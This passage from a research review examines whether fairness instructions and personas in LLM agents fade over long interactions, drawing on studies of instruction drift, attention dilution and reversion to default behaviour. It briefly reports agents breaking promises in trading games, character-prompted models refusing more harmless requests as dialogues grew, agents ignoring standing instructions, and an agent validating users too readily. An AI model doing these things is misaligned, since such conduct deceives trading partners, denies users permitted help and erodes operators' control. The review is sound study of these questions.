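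The difference in wealth is less certain than the difference in conduct. The standard deviations were 84 and 109, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. If each average covers three agents in five runs, the gap of 43 is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Both kinds of agent had the goal of maximising the value of their own resources, so the prosocial agents kept their word while pursuing a selfish goal. But keeping promises was profitable in this game, and it's unclear how reliable the prosocial agents would remain if it reduced their wealth.

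In one run that the researchers describe in detail, trade grew for several rounds and then fell near the end as agents broke more promises. This resembles the last-round effects in human experiments. The decline was not general, as the median value of exchanges across all runs was 6.0 in the middle phase and 6.5 in the closing phase. When the researchers extended the run by ten rounds, trade dropped after the broken promises and then gradually recovered. This recovery fits temporary distrust better than an instruction that has stopped working, though one run can't settle the matter.

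*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these games with a persona in the system prompt. Four small open models each played 20 personas at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for 160 sessions of 15 rounds. In each round, the agent and its partner each said something in Portuguese and then chose to split or steal, with standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt that set its way of speaking but no strategy. The personas ranged from a psychology student who believes the best of people to a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit.

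Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Personas built around trust or duty cooperated most. The two personas that the researchers classed as analytical, a detached rationalist and a risk-taker, had the lowest share of mutual splits. But two of the models, Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B, split in every round of most of their sessions. Only 8 of the 20 personas were in the trusting and dutiful groups, so some of those sessions must have involved personas written to be suspicious, troubled or self-interested.

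This could be reversion to a cooperative default, or the persona may never have had much effect on these models. Telling the two apart requires the round 1 choices and sessions without a persona. Leon and colleagues ran no such sessions, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to separate the effect of the personas from the models' defaults. The partner also had no fixed policy and cooperated most of the time, so some agents with selfish personas may have split to keep earning 3 points a round.

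The two Gemma models varied more. Leon and colleagues classified some of these models' sessions as "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the partner steals and then stealing for the rest of the game. The detection rule cannot distinguish retaliation from drift, because it requires only that the agent split in round 1 and that, after some round in which the partner stole, the agent stole in every remaining round. Suppose an agent's persona fades and it starts stealing in round 11, and its partner steals back in round 12. If the agent keeps stealing, the session counts as grim trigger even though the agent stole first.

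Negotiations offer a finer measure, because an offer can change by small amounts at every turn. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave one agent a high or low level of a personality trait, such as agreeableness, and had it play a buyer asking for a refund from a seller with no personality prompt. They define the buyer's concession as 100% minus the refund it is currently asking for, and plot this over the turns. A rising curve is normal in bargaining and is not evidence of drift by itself, so the relevant measure is whether the gap between the high- and low-agreeableness curves keeps growing, holds or closes. Comparing these two curves would still not show which buyer had moved towards the default, because that requires a buyer without a personality prompt.

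The same study shows that a trait can be more visible in an agent's vocabulary than in other signs of its personality. About 10% of highly agreeable agents' words expressed positive emotion in both friendly small talk and the refund negotiation, compared with under 5% for disagreeable agents. But when another model rated the conversations for personality, the differences between high and low levels of the traits were weaker in the negotiation than in small talk. An operator who checks only whether an agent still sounds kind might therefore miss a change in how it treats people.

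### Fifty rounds and longer

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) has the nearest thing to a long game with prompted social preferences. Groups of agents prompted to be altruistic or selfish harvested from a shared stock for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents typically survived for about 30 rounds, largely regardless of whether they started altruistic or selfish. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they started selfish. Altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes harvested too little and starved.

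How long a group survives is a poor measure of what its members prefer. If altruistic and selfish groups both last 30 rounds, the prompts may have lost their influence, or the groups may have failed for different reasons, the selfish one from taking too much and the altruistic one from taking too little. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each group's harvests, round by round, with those of an unprompted group. The prompt also set only a starting norm, and the researchers wanted to see whether cooperative norms would emerge, so they were partly looking for changes in the agents' behaviour.

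Length alone is not the obstacle. The games in *The Memory Curse* (2026) run for up to 500 rounds, but without a prompted preference.

Even a perfect six-round study would say little about slow drift. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the effect of a prompt halves every 10, 50 or 200 rounds. No one has measured such a rate for a social preference, and the loss need not follow this pattern. The share of the original effect that remains would be:

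| Effect halves every | Round 6 | Round 15 | Round 50 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 71% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| 50 rounds | 93% | 82% | 51% | 6% |
| 200 rounds | 98% | 95% | 84% | 50% |

In the trust game, the selfish persona put ChatGPT-4's returns 32 points below its default. If that gap halved every 50 rounds, it would still be about 30 points in round 6, and a 2-point change is hard to detect in a few hundred games. By round 200, only about 2 points would be left. Six rounds are enough to detect a prompt that stops working almost at once, and fifteen could reveal an effect that halves every 10 rounds if choices were reported round by round and compared with an unprompted control. The rates in the lower two rows matter most for a supplier relationship of two hundred orders, but the existing experiments with prompted players are too short or too coarsely reported to distinguish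 those rates from no loss at all.

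## Why a system prompt loses influence, and whether the loss levels off

Without data from longer games, the best clue to how a prompted preference fades over time is the cause of the fading, because different causes would produce different curves. Most research on the cause tests whether chatbots keep to a format, a language or a word limit, so it is only indirect evidence about social preferences.

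### Attention as a fixed total

The crate buyer's system prompt stays in the context word for word, but its contribution to the calculation behind each new word can change. Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and draw on earlier tokens through a step called attention. For each earlier token *j*, the model computes a score *s* that reflects how relevant the token is at the current position. It then turns the scores into weights:

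weight of token *j* = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over every token *k* in the context)

The model uses these weights to average the information stored at earlier tokens. It does this in many parallel units, called heads, in each of many layers. The weights in each head add up to 1, so any weight on new text leaves less for old text.

Suppose each word is one token and an attention head scores every word of a 100-word system prompt 2 points higher than any other word. Each prompt word then gets e², or about 7.4, times the attention weight of an ordinary word. With 500 words of messages in the context, the prompt gets about 60% of the total weight. With 99,500 words, it gets 0.7%, and keeping it at 60% would require a gap of about 7.3 points. Trained models can produce gaps that large because scores depend on content, so a longer record tends to dilute the prompt but doesn't have to.

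### Instruction drift between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that this loss of attention explains why chatbots stop following their system prompts. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. At each round, they also had the agent answer a test question in place of its partner's message, without adding the question to the conversation. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

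Averaged over 200 conversations, the score fell gradually over the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. The agents drifted toward following their partner's instruction. The drift also appeared when the partner's system prompt was empty, so it did not depend on a conflicting instruction.

The researchers then tracked the share of attention that one head in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly flat while the agent wrote its reply. Simple dilution would have lowered the share with every new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the partner's words bring in unrelated material. If that holds for trading agents, a supplier's long emails would weaken the prompt's influence more than the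 agent's own long replies would.

This evidence is correlational, and Li and colleagues describe drift and falling attention as occurring together. They measured behaviour in one model and attention in another, and they report attention for a single head. Other things also accumulate over the rounds, such as the partner's text and the agent's own lapses, and any of them could cause the drift.

They came closer to a causal test with a fix called split-softmax, which boosts attention to the prompt while the model is running. If π is the prompt's share of attention, the method replaces it with

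π′ = π^k, where *k* lies between 0 and 1

and scales down the weights on the other tokens so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%, while a share of 64% becomes 80%, so the boost is proportionally larger when the prompt has lost more attention.

Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better in 16-turn conversations but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For the same loss in accuracy, it did at least as well overall as reinserting the system prompt before user messages, though reinsertion worked better late in the conversation. These tests used only five system prompts. Boosting attention to the system prompt could also help even if lost attention had not caused the drift.

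### What remains of a prompt when the later text is fixed

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran a more controlled experiment that gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states were at each later point. It applies the matched comparison to the model's internal activity instead of its choices.

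The difference shrank roughly as a power law, t^(−α), where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers, so ten times as much text cut the difference to about 20–28% of its earlier size. A power law falls more and more slowly but never levels off. Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the prompt's effect must eventually vanish if the later text is held fixed. The proof gives no useful limit at the lengths tested, because trained models can give some tokens scores millions of times higher than others.

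Xiang's experiment provides causal evidence for dilution. Adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution stopped the decay in models early in training. The work also weakens the evidence from attention shares, because trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token, which carries little information about the prompt. A prompt's share of attention can therefore misrepresent how much of its influence remains.

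In multi-turn conversations, an attention boost that grew with the length of the text tended to improve compliance, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. Xiang concludes that the benefit came from the extra attention itself. The largest model in these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the longest text was about 2,000 tokens, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a commercial agent with a record of 100,000 words.

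The fixed text also leaves out the agent's own past offers, which could carry the prompt's effect forward.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, followed instructions for up to 50 turns. They used 28 instructions that a program can check, such as replying in bullet points or never using a certain word. In one test, the earlier replies in the conversation all followed the instruction except for one, five turns before the end. The results for Gemma2 27B, without any fix, were:

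| Share of replies that complied | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions | 74% | 34% | 32% |
| Style | 84% | 9% | 2% |
| Security and alignment | 65% | 55% | 58% |

Overall compliance seems to level off at about a third, but the pattern differs by type of instruction. Compliance with the style instructions fell almost to zero, where it could hardly fall further. The plateau for the security and alignment instructions may partly reflect the model's default behavior, because these instructions mostly banned words that a model would leave out of many replies anyway.

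Robinette and colleagues also tried a stronger form of boosted attention. It computes attention to the instruction separately from attention to the rest of the conversation, then gives the instruction a fixed weight of 0.6 however long the conversation is. With this method, Gemma2 27B complied in 81% to 85% of replies at all three lengths. Compliance in the much smaller Gemma 7B fell from between 55% and 58% to about 40%, largely because it dodged more questions. The study put its instructions in the user's messages, not the system prompt, and covered four models, all from the Gemma and Llama 3 families. It found that whether the earlier replies had complied mattered more than the instruction's position.

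Newer models have the problem too. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that accuracy fell over 50 turns even with a single constraint, set in the first turn. It tested models including one that ranked near the top of a public instruction-following leaderboard in February 2026. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an agent in a randomised trial, found that the share of replies that kept to a length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

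*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that coding agents still followed a standing instruction 55% of the time after they first ignored it. The instruction probably kept some influence, because an agent that had lost it altogether would have stopped complying.

Another explanation is that a model lacks a way to suppress a habitual response when an instruction calls for a different one. Neuroscience News reports that Patel, Wang and Fan tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of printed colour words. This is hard when the word "red" appears in blue. The models did well on short lists, but on longer ones their accuracy on the conflicting items fell towards chance, even though they could still read the words almost perfectly. This return to the habitual response resembles reversion, but naming colours is a very different task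 from bargaining with a supplier.

The main study used models that are now old. A smaller follow-up in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only "slight" improvements, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test*. *CogBattery* (2026) suggests that size makes a large difference. Across its models, 38% of answers to conflicting items were the word itself, compared with 4% for people, but models with at least 27 billion parameters exceeded the human rate by only about 9 percentage points. The largest current models may therefore not fail as the older ones did.

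A system prompt can also lose to a conflicting user message without any decay in its influence. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with a system prompt and a single user message that contradicted it, for example about whether to answer in JSON, a data format, or in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts, while the most compliant model did so in 96%. A simple classifier could predict from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity which instruction the model would follow, with 97% accuracy. Adding a suitable signal to that activity raised compliance from 13% to 53% on a subset of the conflicts. The system prompt's instruction had reached the model's internal state but had little effect on its output. For the same reason, the crate buyer could agree on day one when a supplier asks it to drop its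 usual terms, which would not be drift.

### Drift with a restoring force

All of these results are compatible with a decline that continues until nothing is left. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead. They measure it with the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. At each turn, they compare the next-token probabilities of the model being tested with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which has the original goal and the whole conversation in its context. The divergence D at turn *t* then follows a recurrence, a rule that gives each value from the one before:

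D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The term g_t(D_t) is the systematic change from one turn to the next, and it can depend on how far the model has already moved. The term η_t is random variation of limited size, and δ_t is the correction from a reminder, which is zero when there is no reminder.

Whether drift stops depends on g. If it always adds 2, the divergence reaches 20 after ten turns and 200 after a hundred. Now suppose that g is a restoring force, meaning that it weakens as the divergence grows and reverses if the divergence goes too far:

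g(D) = r × (M − D)

With r = 0.2, M = 10 and a starting divergence of zero, each turn closes a fifth of the remaining distance to M. The divergence grows by 2 in the first turn, 1.6 in the second and 1.28 in the third. It reaches 8.9 after ten turns and then levels off just below 10. A system prompt could plausibly exert a restoring force because the model processes it again at every step.

Under the same formula, reminders that make a correction of δ at every turn would lower the plateau from M to M − δ/r, so a correction of 1 would bring it from 10 to 5. The effect of a single reminder fades, with about a third of its benefit (0.8⁵) left after five turns.

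Dongre and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. Divergence went up and down without growing steadily. In the second, the models played customers of a shop or an airline in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test that gives each customer a fixed goal and personality. Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from the early to the late turns.

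Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer-service conversations lowered average divergence by between 6% and 12%, depending on the model. A separate model scored how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile, and these scores rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. For some models, divergence began to rise again after the reminders, as the formula predicts for occasional corrections.

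The case for a restoring force is weaker than the case against runaway drift. Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in divergence on its current level:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

They read a negative *b* as a restoring force and −a/b as the plateau. But independent random draws around a fixed average also give a *b* of about −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The fitted value for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05, so one turn's divergence is almost no help in predicting the next. Llama and GPT-4.1 may have differed by a constant amount, plus noise, with no gradual drift to restrain.

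The estimates with reminders are also hard to interpret. The estimated plateau rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model and fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model. But *b* for the 8B model was −2.44, which means any deviation from the plateau would change sign and grow 1.44-fold each turn, so the divergence would never settle there.

### Three curves that look alike over ten rounds

Eight or ten turns are also too few to identify a plateau. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the effect of a fairness instruction follows one of three curves. In the first it loses 2% of its remaining size every round. In the second, half of the effect is permanent and the other half loses 4% a round. The third is a power law with α = 0.6, scaled to start at about the same speed. The persistence ratios would be:

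| | Exponential decay | Decay to a plateau | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Round 5 | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Round 10 | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Round 50 | 37% | 57% | 56% |
| Round 100 | 14% | 51% | 42% |
| Round 200 | 2% | 50% | 30% |

An agent might give away 50% with the instruction and 30% without it. If the 30% default stays constant, the agent would give 46.7% at round 10 under exponential decay and 46.9% with a plateau, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred games. At round 100, it would give 32.7% and 40.2%. The plateau and the power law still predict almost the same giving at round 50, so telling them apart would take a hundred rounds or more.

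The difference matters for a firm that wants its buyer to stay fair. The buyer prefers the fair price of $80 to $65 only if β, its dislike of being ahead, is above 0.5. Suppose β is 0.2 by default, the instruction raises it to 0.7, and this increase then follows the curves in the table. The buyer switches to $65 at round 27 under exponential decay, round 41 with a plateau and round 42 under the power law. A gradual loss of influence can therefore change the price suddenly, even with a plateau at half strength.

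If a stronger instruction raised the initial β to 0.9, the outcomes would differ more. With a plateau, β would never fall below 0.55 and the buyer would stay fair for all 200 orders. The buyer would stop being fair at round 43 under exponential decay and at round 95 under the power law, so a stronger instruction is a lasting solution only if the loss levels off.

It is uncertain whether stronger wording can do that much for a disposition. The agent in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* was instructed not to be overly agreeable, yet it validated what users said in 52% of its turns. The figure was 84% in an earlier study with a milder caution, so the firmer wording may have helped, though the users also differed. An instruction to challenge users made no difference. "Be fair to suppliers" is closer to these instructions than to a word limit, so its effect may be small from the first order,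 however it declines later.

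## Where behaviour goes when the prompt weakens

An agent whose fairness instruction has weakened might go back to bargaining as the unprompted model would, or it might drift towards some other behaviour. Li and colleagues' chatbots, for example, drifted towards following their partner's instruction. To show reversion, an experimenter has to track the agent's distance from its assigned disposition and from the unprompted model, and find that the first distance grows while the second shrinks.

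### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, took both measurements in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of seven models. The system prompt assigned the model one of eight fictional characters, such as Gaston, the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000. A ninth condition with no character served as the baseline.

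Each model went through two kinds of dialogue. In the interview-style dialogues, the user asked the character about itself, such as what its favourite book was. In the task-oriented dialogues, the user made requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day plan for Lyon. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so unlike a trading partner, the user never reacted to the model. They also ran every dialogue twice, changing the order of the messages.

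To avoid running a new long dialogue for every test question, the researchers cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the whole dialogue, and placed each excerpt before the test question. A 108-round dialogue, for example, would give excerpts of 0, 12, 24 and so on up to 108 rounds. The model therefore answered the same question ten times, with more history each time, and its answers were never added to the dialogue. The tests covered personality, knowledge of the character's life, general tasks, strict format rules and requests that a model should or should not refuse. A second model scored most of the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with one author's on a sample of 250.

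The personality test was an interview that scores a speaker on five traits, including agreeableness. As the history grew, the models' scores moved away from the character's known scores and towards the baseline's. The movement was larger in the task-oriented dialogues, and differences in token length did not explain this. The character description was still in the context even in the longest dialogues, which were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens long, because the models could read at least 131,000.

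Scores could also converge if the character and the baseline were both moving to some third place, but the wording of the answers is evidence against that. The researchers first listed word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the baseline's when there was no history, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the unprompted model. As the dialogues grew, the characters' patterns became rarer and the baseline's became more common, so the answers were moving towards the model's original default. With the full dialogue in the context, the researchers found 41% fewer patterns that separated characters from the baseline (95% interval 37% to 46%), so the return was only partial after 100 rounds.

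One result does not fit a simple return to the default. The characters at first refused fewer harmful requests than the baseline, and over the dialogues their refusals rose towards the baseline's level, as expected under reversion. But they also at first refused more harmless requests than the baseline, and in the interview-style dialogues they came to refuse even more of them. Larger models lost less of the character, though even the largest lost a statistically significant amount.

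A fictional character such as Gaston is an imperfect stand-in for a fairness rule, because a model can lose much of his voice, biography and opinions without changing any of its decisions. A fairness rule affects choices, and a model might keep following it after its tone stops being kind. Character prompts also move a model far from its default behaviour, so it has further to revert, while a fairness prompt may move it only a little.

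The rule and the character also differ in how much they bear on the work. A request for shortbread gives the model no reason to act like a vampire, whereas every order the crate buyer places involves a decision about fairness. In that respect the buyer's situation resembles the interview-style dialogues, where the character faded more slowly. But a firm also wants low prices, which conflicts directly with fairness. Because these differences could make drift either slower or faster, the experiment is better evidence about the direction of drift than about its speed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues leave roles from real applications to future work.

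*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes the same pattern in a system that gives the model a compressed backstory. As the dialogue grew longer, the replies increasingly resembled those of the base model. This observation comes from an appendix on the system's failures, not from a dedicated experiment.

### When the prompt drops out altogether

The clearest example of how an agent behaves without its persona prompt comes from a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of the software's regular automated check-in messages, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. This happened because the software included the persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of each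 session, while keeping the conversation history throughout. At first, Fraile Navarro suspected that the repetitive check-ins had crowded out the persona.

Fraile Navarro then ran the agent with and without the fault. With the persona in the system prompt at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed, whether 1 or 15 check-ins came first. Without it, 37 of 40 sessions failed, for example because the agent ignored the user or denied being Paul. All ten of these sessions with a single check-in failed, and more check-ins did not make failure more likely. In ten sessions where he put the persona back for the test message, the agent acted as Paul every time.

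The agents that lost the persona mostly went back to the model's trained identity, a change that an operator reading only the conversation could miss. In one variant, the user's message did not mention Paul by name, and all ten agents without the persona replied normally. When asked who they were, all ten said Claude. Fraile Navarro confirmed the fault by logging the text that the software sent to the model. If the crate buyer's price dropped overnight, the same check would show whether the fairness line was still in that text.

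The evidence covers only one model and one persona, and it concerns what the agent called itself, which is easier to retain than a way of treating people. An agent whose persona stays in the prompt could keep using the persona's name while becoming less generous. The fault also did not always return the agent to its default. When a conversation with a person that included many references to Paul came before the first turn without the persona, none of 20 sessions showed the split, so the agent kept the persona from the record alone for at least one more turn.

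### Defaults that move

These findings suggest that a model returns to its default behaviour as the prompt weakens, but the default also changes during an interaction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded its internal activity as it answered a fixed set of questions. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, and the model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its trained character, the helpful assistant.

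Next, they let the models talk to simulated users with no system prompt at all, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. While helping with code or writing, the models stayed close to their starting character. In therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, all three moved a long way from it. There was no prompted persona to lose, so this was drift in the default itself. (A technique that the researchers call activation capping can limit the movement.)

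The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written and did not drift steadily. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. If the same holds for a buying agent, a supplier's message about invoices would not change the agent's default behaviour. A message about a failing business and sleepless nights might change it, and the next invoice might restore it. This is only a conjecture about trade, because Lu and colleagues measured how much the model resembled its usual character, not how it divided money.

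Long transcripts also shift the default. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some with thousands of turns. They cut one session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and gave 23 models the transcript up to each point. They then asked personal questions, such as which programming language the model liked best, in a copy of the conversation that they later discarded. After a long coding session, a model that would say it has no preferences in a fresh chat might name Python and explain why.

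A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept to the cautious tone of the default assistant. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, and defined drift as the difference between the two scores. Drift was at least 0.30 points for 17 of the 23 models. It generally appeared early and did not keep growing. It also persisted after compaction, in which a program replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Across the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, drift changed by an average of only −0.03 points.

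The size of this drift is uncertain. When five judge models scored the larger set of sessions, they disagreed even on whether the average difference was positive, though their rankings of the models were more consistent. The difference also varies widely among newer models, from 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 to almost none for GPT-6. The transcript in the 23-model comparison came from Claude, so the other models were continuing work they had not done. The questions measured tone and stated tastes, which may have little to do with how an agent treats a supplier.

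Ding and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that coding keeps a model near its default, probably because the two teams measured at different moments. Lu and colleagues observed models while they were answering requests about code, whereas Ding and colleagues set the coding aside and asked about the model itself. A long working record could change a model's answer to an unusual question without changing its ordinary task replies. Different models and much longer records may also explain some of the gap. Nobody seems to have run both measurements on the same conversations.

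When models talk to each other, the conversation also influences where they end up. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, converted every reply into an embedding, and compared where the debates finished. When two copies of the same model debated, the replies began in a similar place and gradually settled into a region typical of that model, which they call an attractor. The same pattern appeared when neither copy had to defend a side, so the debate roles did not cause it.

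When two different models debated, their final replies were on average about 24% closer together than the regions where each had finished when debating itself. Ko and Geiping found that models differed in how far they moved from their own region towards their partner's. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (reaching the partner's region), GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Most models also moved in directions unrelated to the partner.

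Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutrality whether the system prompt told them to support or oppose the topic, and some GPT models told to oppose it even became more supportive. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no assigned position, so its default alone could have kept it there. The researchers measured stance with a questionnaire that the model filled in after each turn, and the answers may not match what a model would do with money at stake.

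### How reversion and a moving default fit together

A prompted agent can revert to its default while the default moves. An agent's choice at any round has two parts:

choice at round *t* = default at round *t* + remaining effect of the prompt at round *t*

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the prompt's remaining effect shrinks, while Lu, Ding and their colleagues found that the model's default behaviour changes with the conversation. Ko and Geiping add that the partner's identity can influence where the agent settles. The two accounts are compatible because an agent's behaviour is the sum of its default and the prompt's remaining effect, and each account describes one of these.

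The two changes can hide each other. Suppose an agent gives away 30% by default and a fairness instruction raises this to 50%, an effect of 20 points. After 100 rounds the effect has fallen to 8 points, but the default has risen to 40% because the partner has been friendly, so the agent gives 48%. An operator who tracks only the agent's choices would see a 2-point drop and conclude that the instruction works almost as well as it did at the start, when it has lost 60% of its effect. If the partner then turned harsh, the default could return to 30% and the agent's giving would drop suddenly to 38%, which is 12 points below the original 50% because the instruction's effect had weakened much earlier.

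A falling default, by contrast, can look like reversion even when the prompt's effect has not weakened. Running the model with and without the prompt on the same record separates the two cases, but few of the studies above did this. In *Persistent Personas?*, for instance, the baseline's history contained its own earlier replies instead of the character's. The user's messages came from the same pool for both versions, which removes only part of the problem.

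### Prompts that hold, and prompts that never take hold

Some researchers see stability as an advantage of AI agents. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose that negotiation researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance by prompt and vary both in small steps, which is hard to do with people. They argue that people change their behaviour when they get tired or when the other side is hostile, while an agent can remain warm towards a hostile counterpart. They also argue that a bad negotiation does not affect an agent's next one. That is true if the next negotiation starts with an empty context, but a bad negotiation could still affect an agent that keeps a record of past dealings.

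Vaccaro and Curhan describe a method but do not test whether the agent can hold its profile. For that claim they cite a conference paper on persona stability by five researchers. The same researchers report a more mixed result in a second paper, *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played people with strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or had no persona. Each model talked for 18 turns to a neutral listener. After turns 6, 12 and 18, it filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms, and three of the seven models rated the transcript so far on the same 36-point scale.

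The models' own answers hardly changed. The raters, however, saw the personas fade:

| Persona | Change in self-report, turn 6 to 18 | Change in raters' score, turn 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate signs | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Weak signs | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| No persona | not given here | +0.40 |

The last column is consistent with partial reversion. In a separate test, raters gave the unprompted models a score of about 2, the strong persona 20 and the weak persona less than 1. The personas far above the default moved down towards it, and the weak persona, which was already close to it, stayed about the same. The gap between the strong persona and no persona shrank by 3.9 points in 12 turns. The persona may have faded more than this by the later turns, because the raters scored the whole transcript up to each point and not just the newest part. The strong persona's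 score fell by 5.5 points in GPT-5.1 and 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An agent can therefore describe its persona accurately while acting it out less and less. Vaccaro and Curhan may still be right that agents are steadier than people, since none of these studies compared the two on the same task. The listener in *Stable Personas* was neutral by design, and a hostile supplier would be a harder test. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which followed five models playing students with ADHD, found that structured conversations kept behaviour steadier over time and that moderate personas were the least stable. If the same is true of social preferences, an instruction to be "somewhat generous" may be less reliable than one to split everything equally.

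The strongest evidence that assigned values can last comes from a larger simulation. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 personas from a worldwide survey of values, each with a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, played them in about 3,900 conversations on subjects such as union membership and water limits for farmers. Agents had six conversations on average and added a summary to their memory after each one. Another model judged which values the agents expressed.

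| | Expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the stricter of the study's two criteria, under which a balanced position does not match a persona assigned to one side. Few agents drifted, but fewer than half had expressed their assigned values at the start. The values the agents expressed were also distorted in a consistent direction. According to the survey, 10.3% of the personas combined traditional and survival values, but by the end 18.4% of the GPT-4o agents and 39.2% of the Gemma agents did. The GPT-4o share exceeds the survey share by about 8 percentage points, but only 1.9% of agents drifted, so most of the distortion must have been present within the first two conversations.

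The low drift rates are only limited evidence that the personas were stable. Atif and colleagues compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a persona that gave way during the first conversation would count as unfaithful rather than drifting. The agents also carried short summaries from one conversation to the next instead of full transcripts, which helped the personas last. The study is still useful evidence that agents can keep whatever values they start with across several conversations, and it suggests that an operator should check whether a prompt works on the first day before asking how long it will last.

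Other instructions in the prompt explain part of the early failure. Agents with a persuasive communication style had roughly three to five times the odds of departing from their assigned values, depending on the model. When the researchers removed personal details, such as age, religion and occupation, from a subset of 82 personas, GPT-4o's rate of expressing the assigned values rose to 71%. A crate buyer told both to be fair and to negotiate persuasively may face a similar conflict from its first order.

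### What this implies for fair and selfish prompts

With no matched comparison over a long game to draw on, what follows is an inference from the studies of characters, traits and values.

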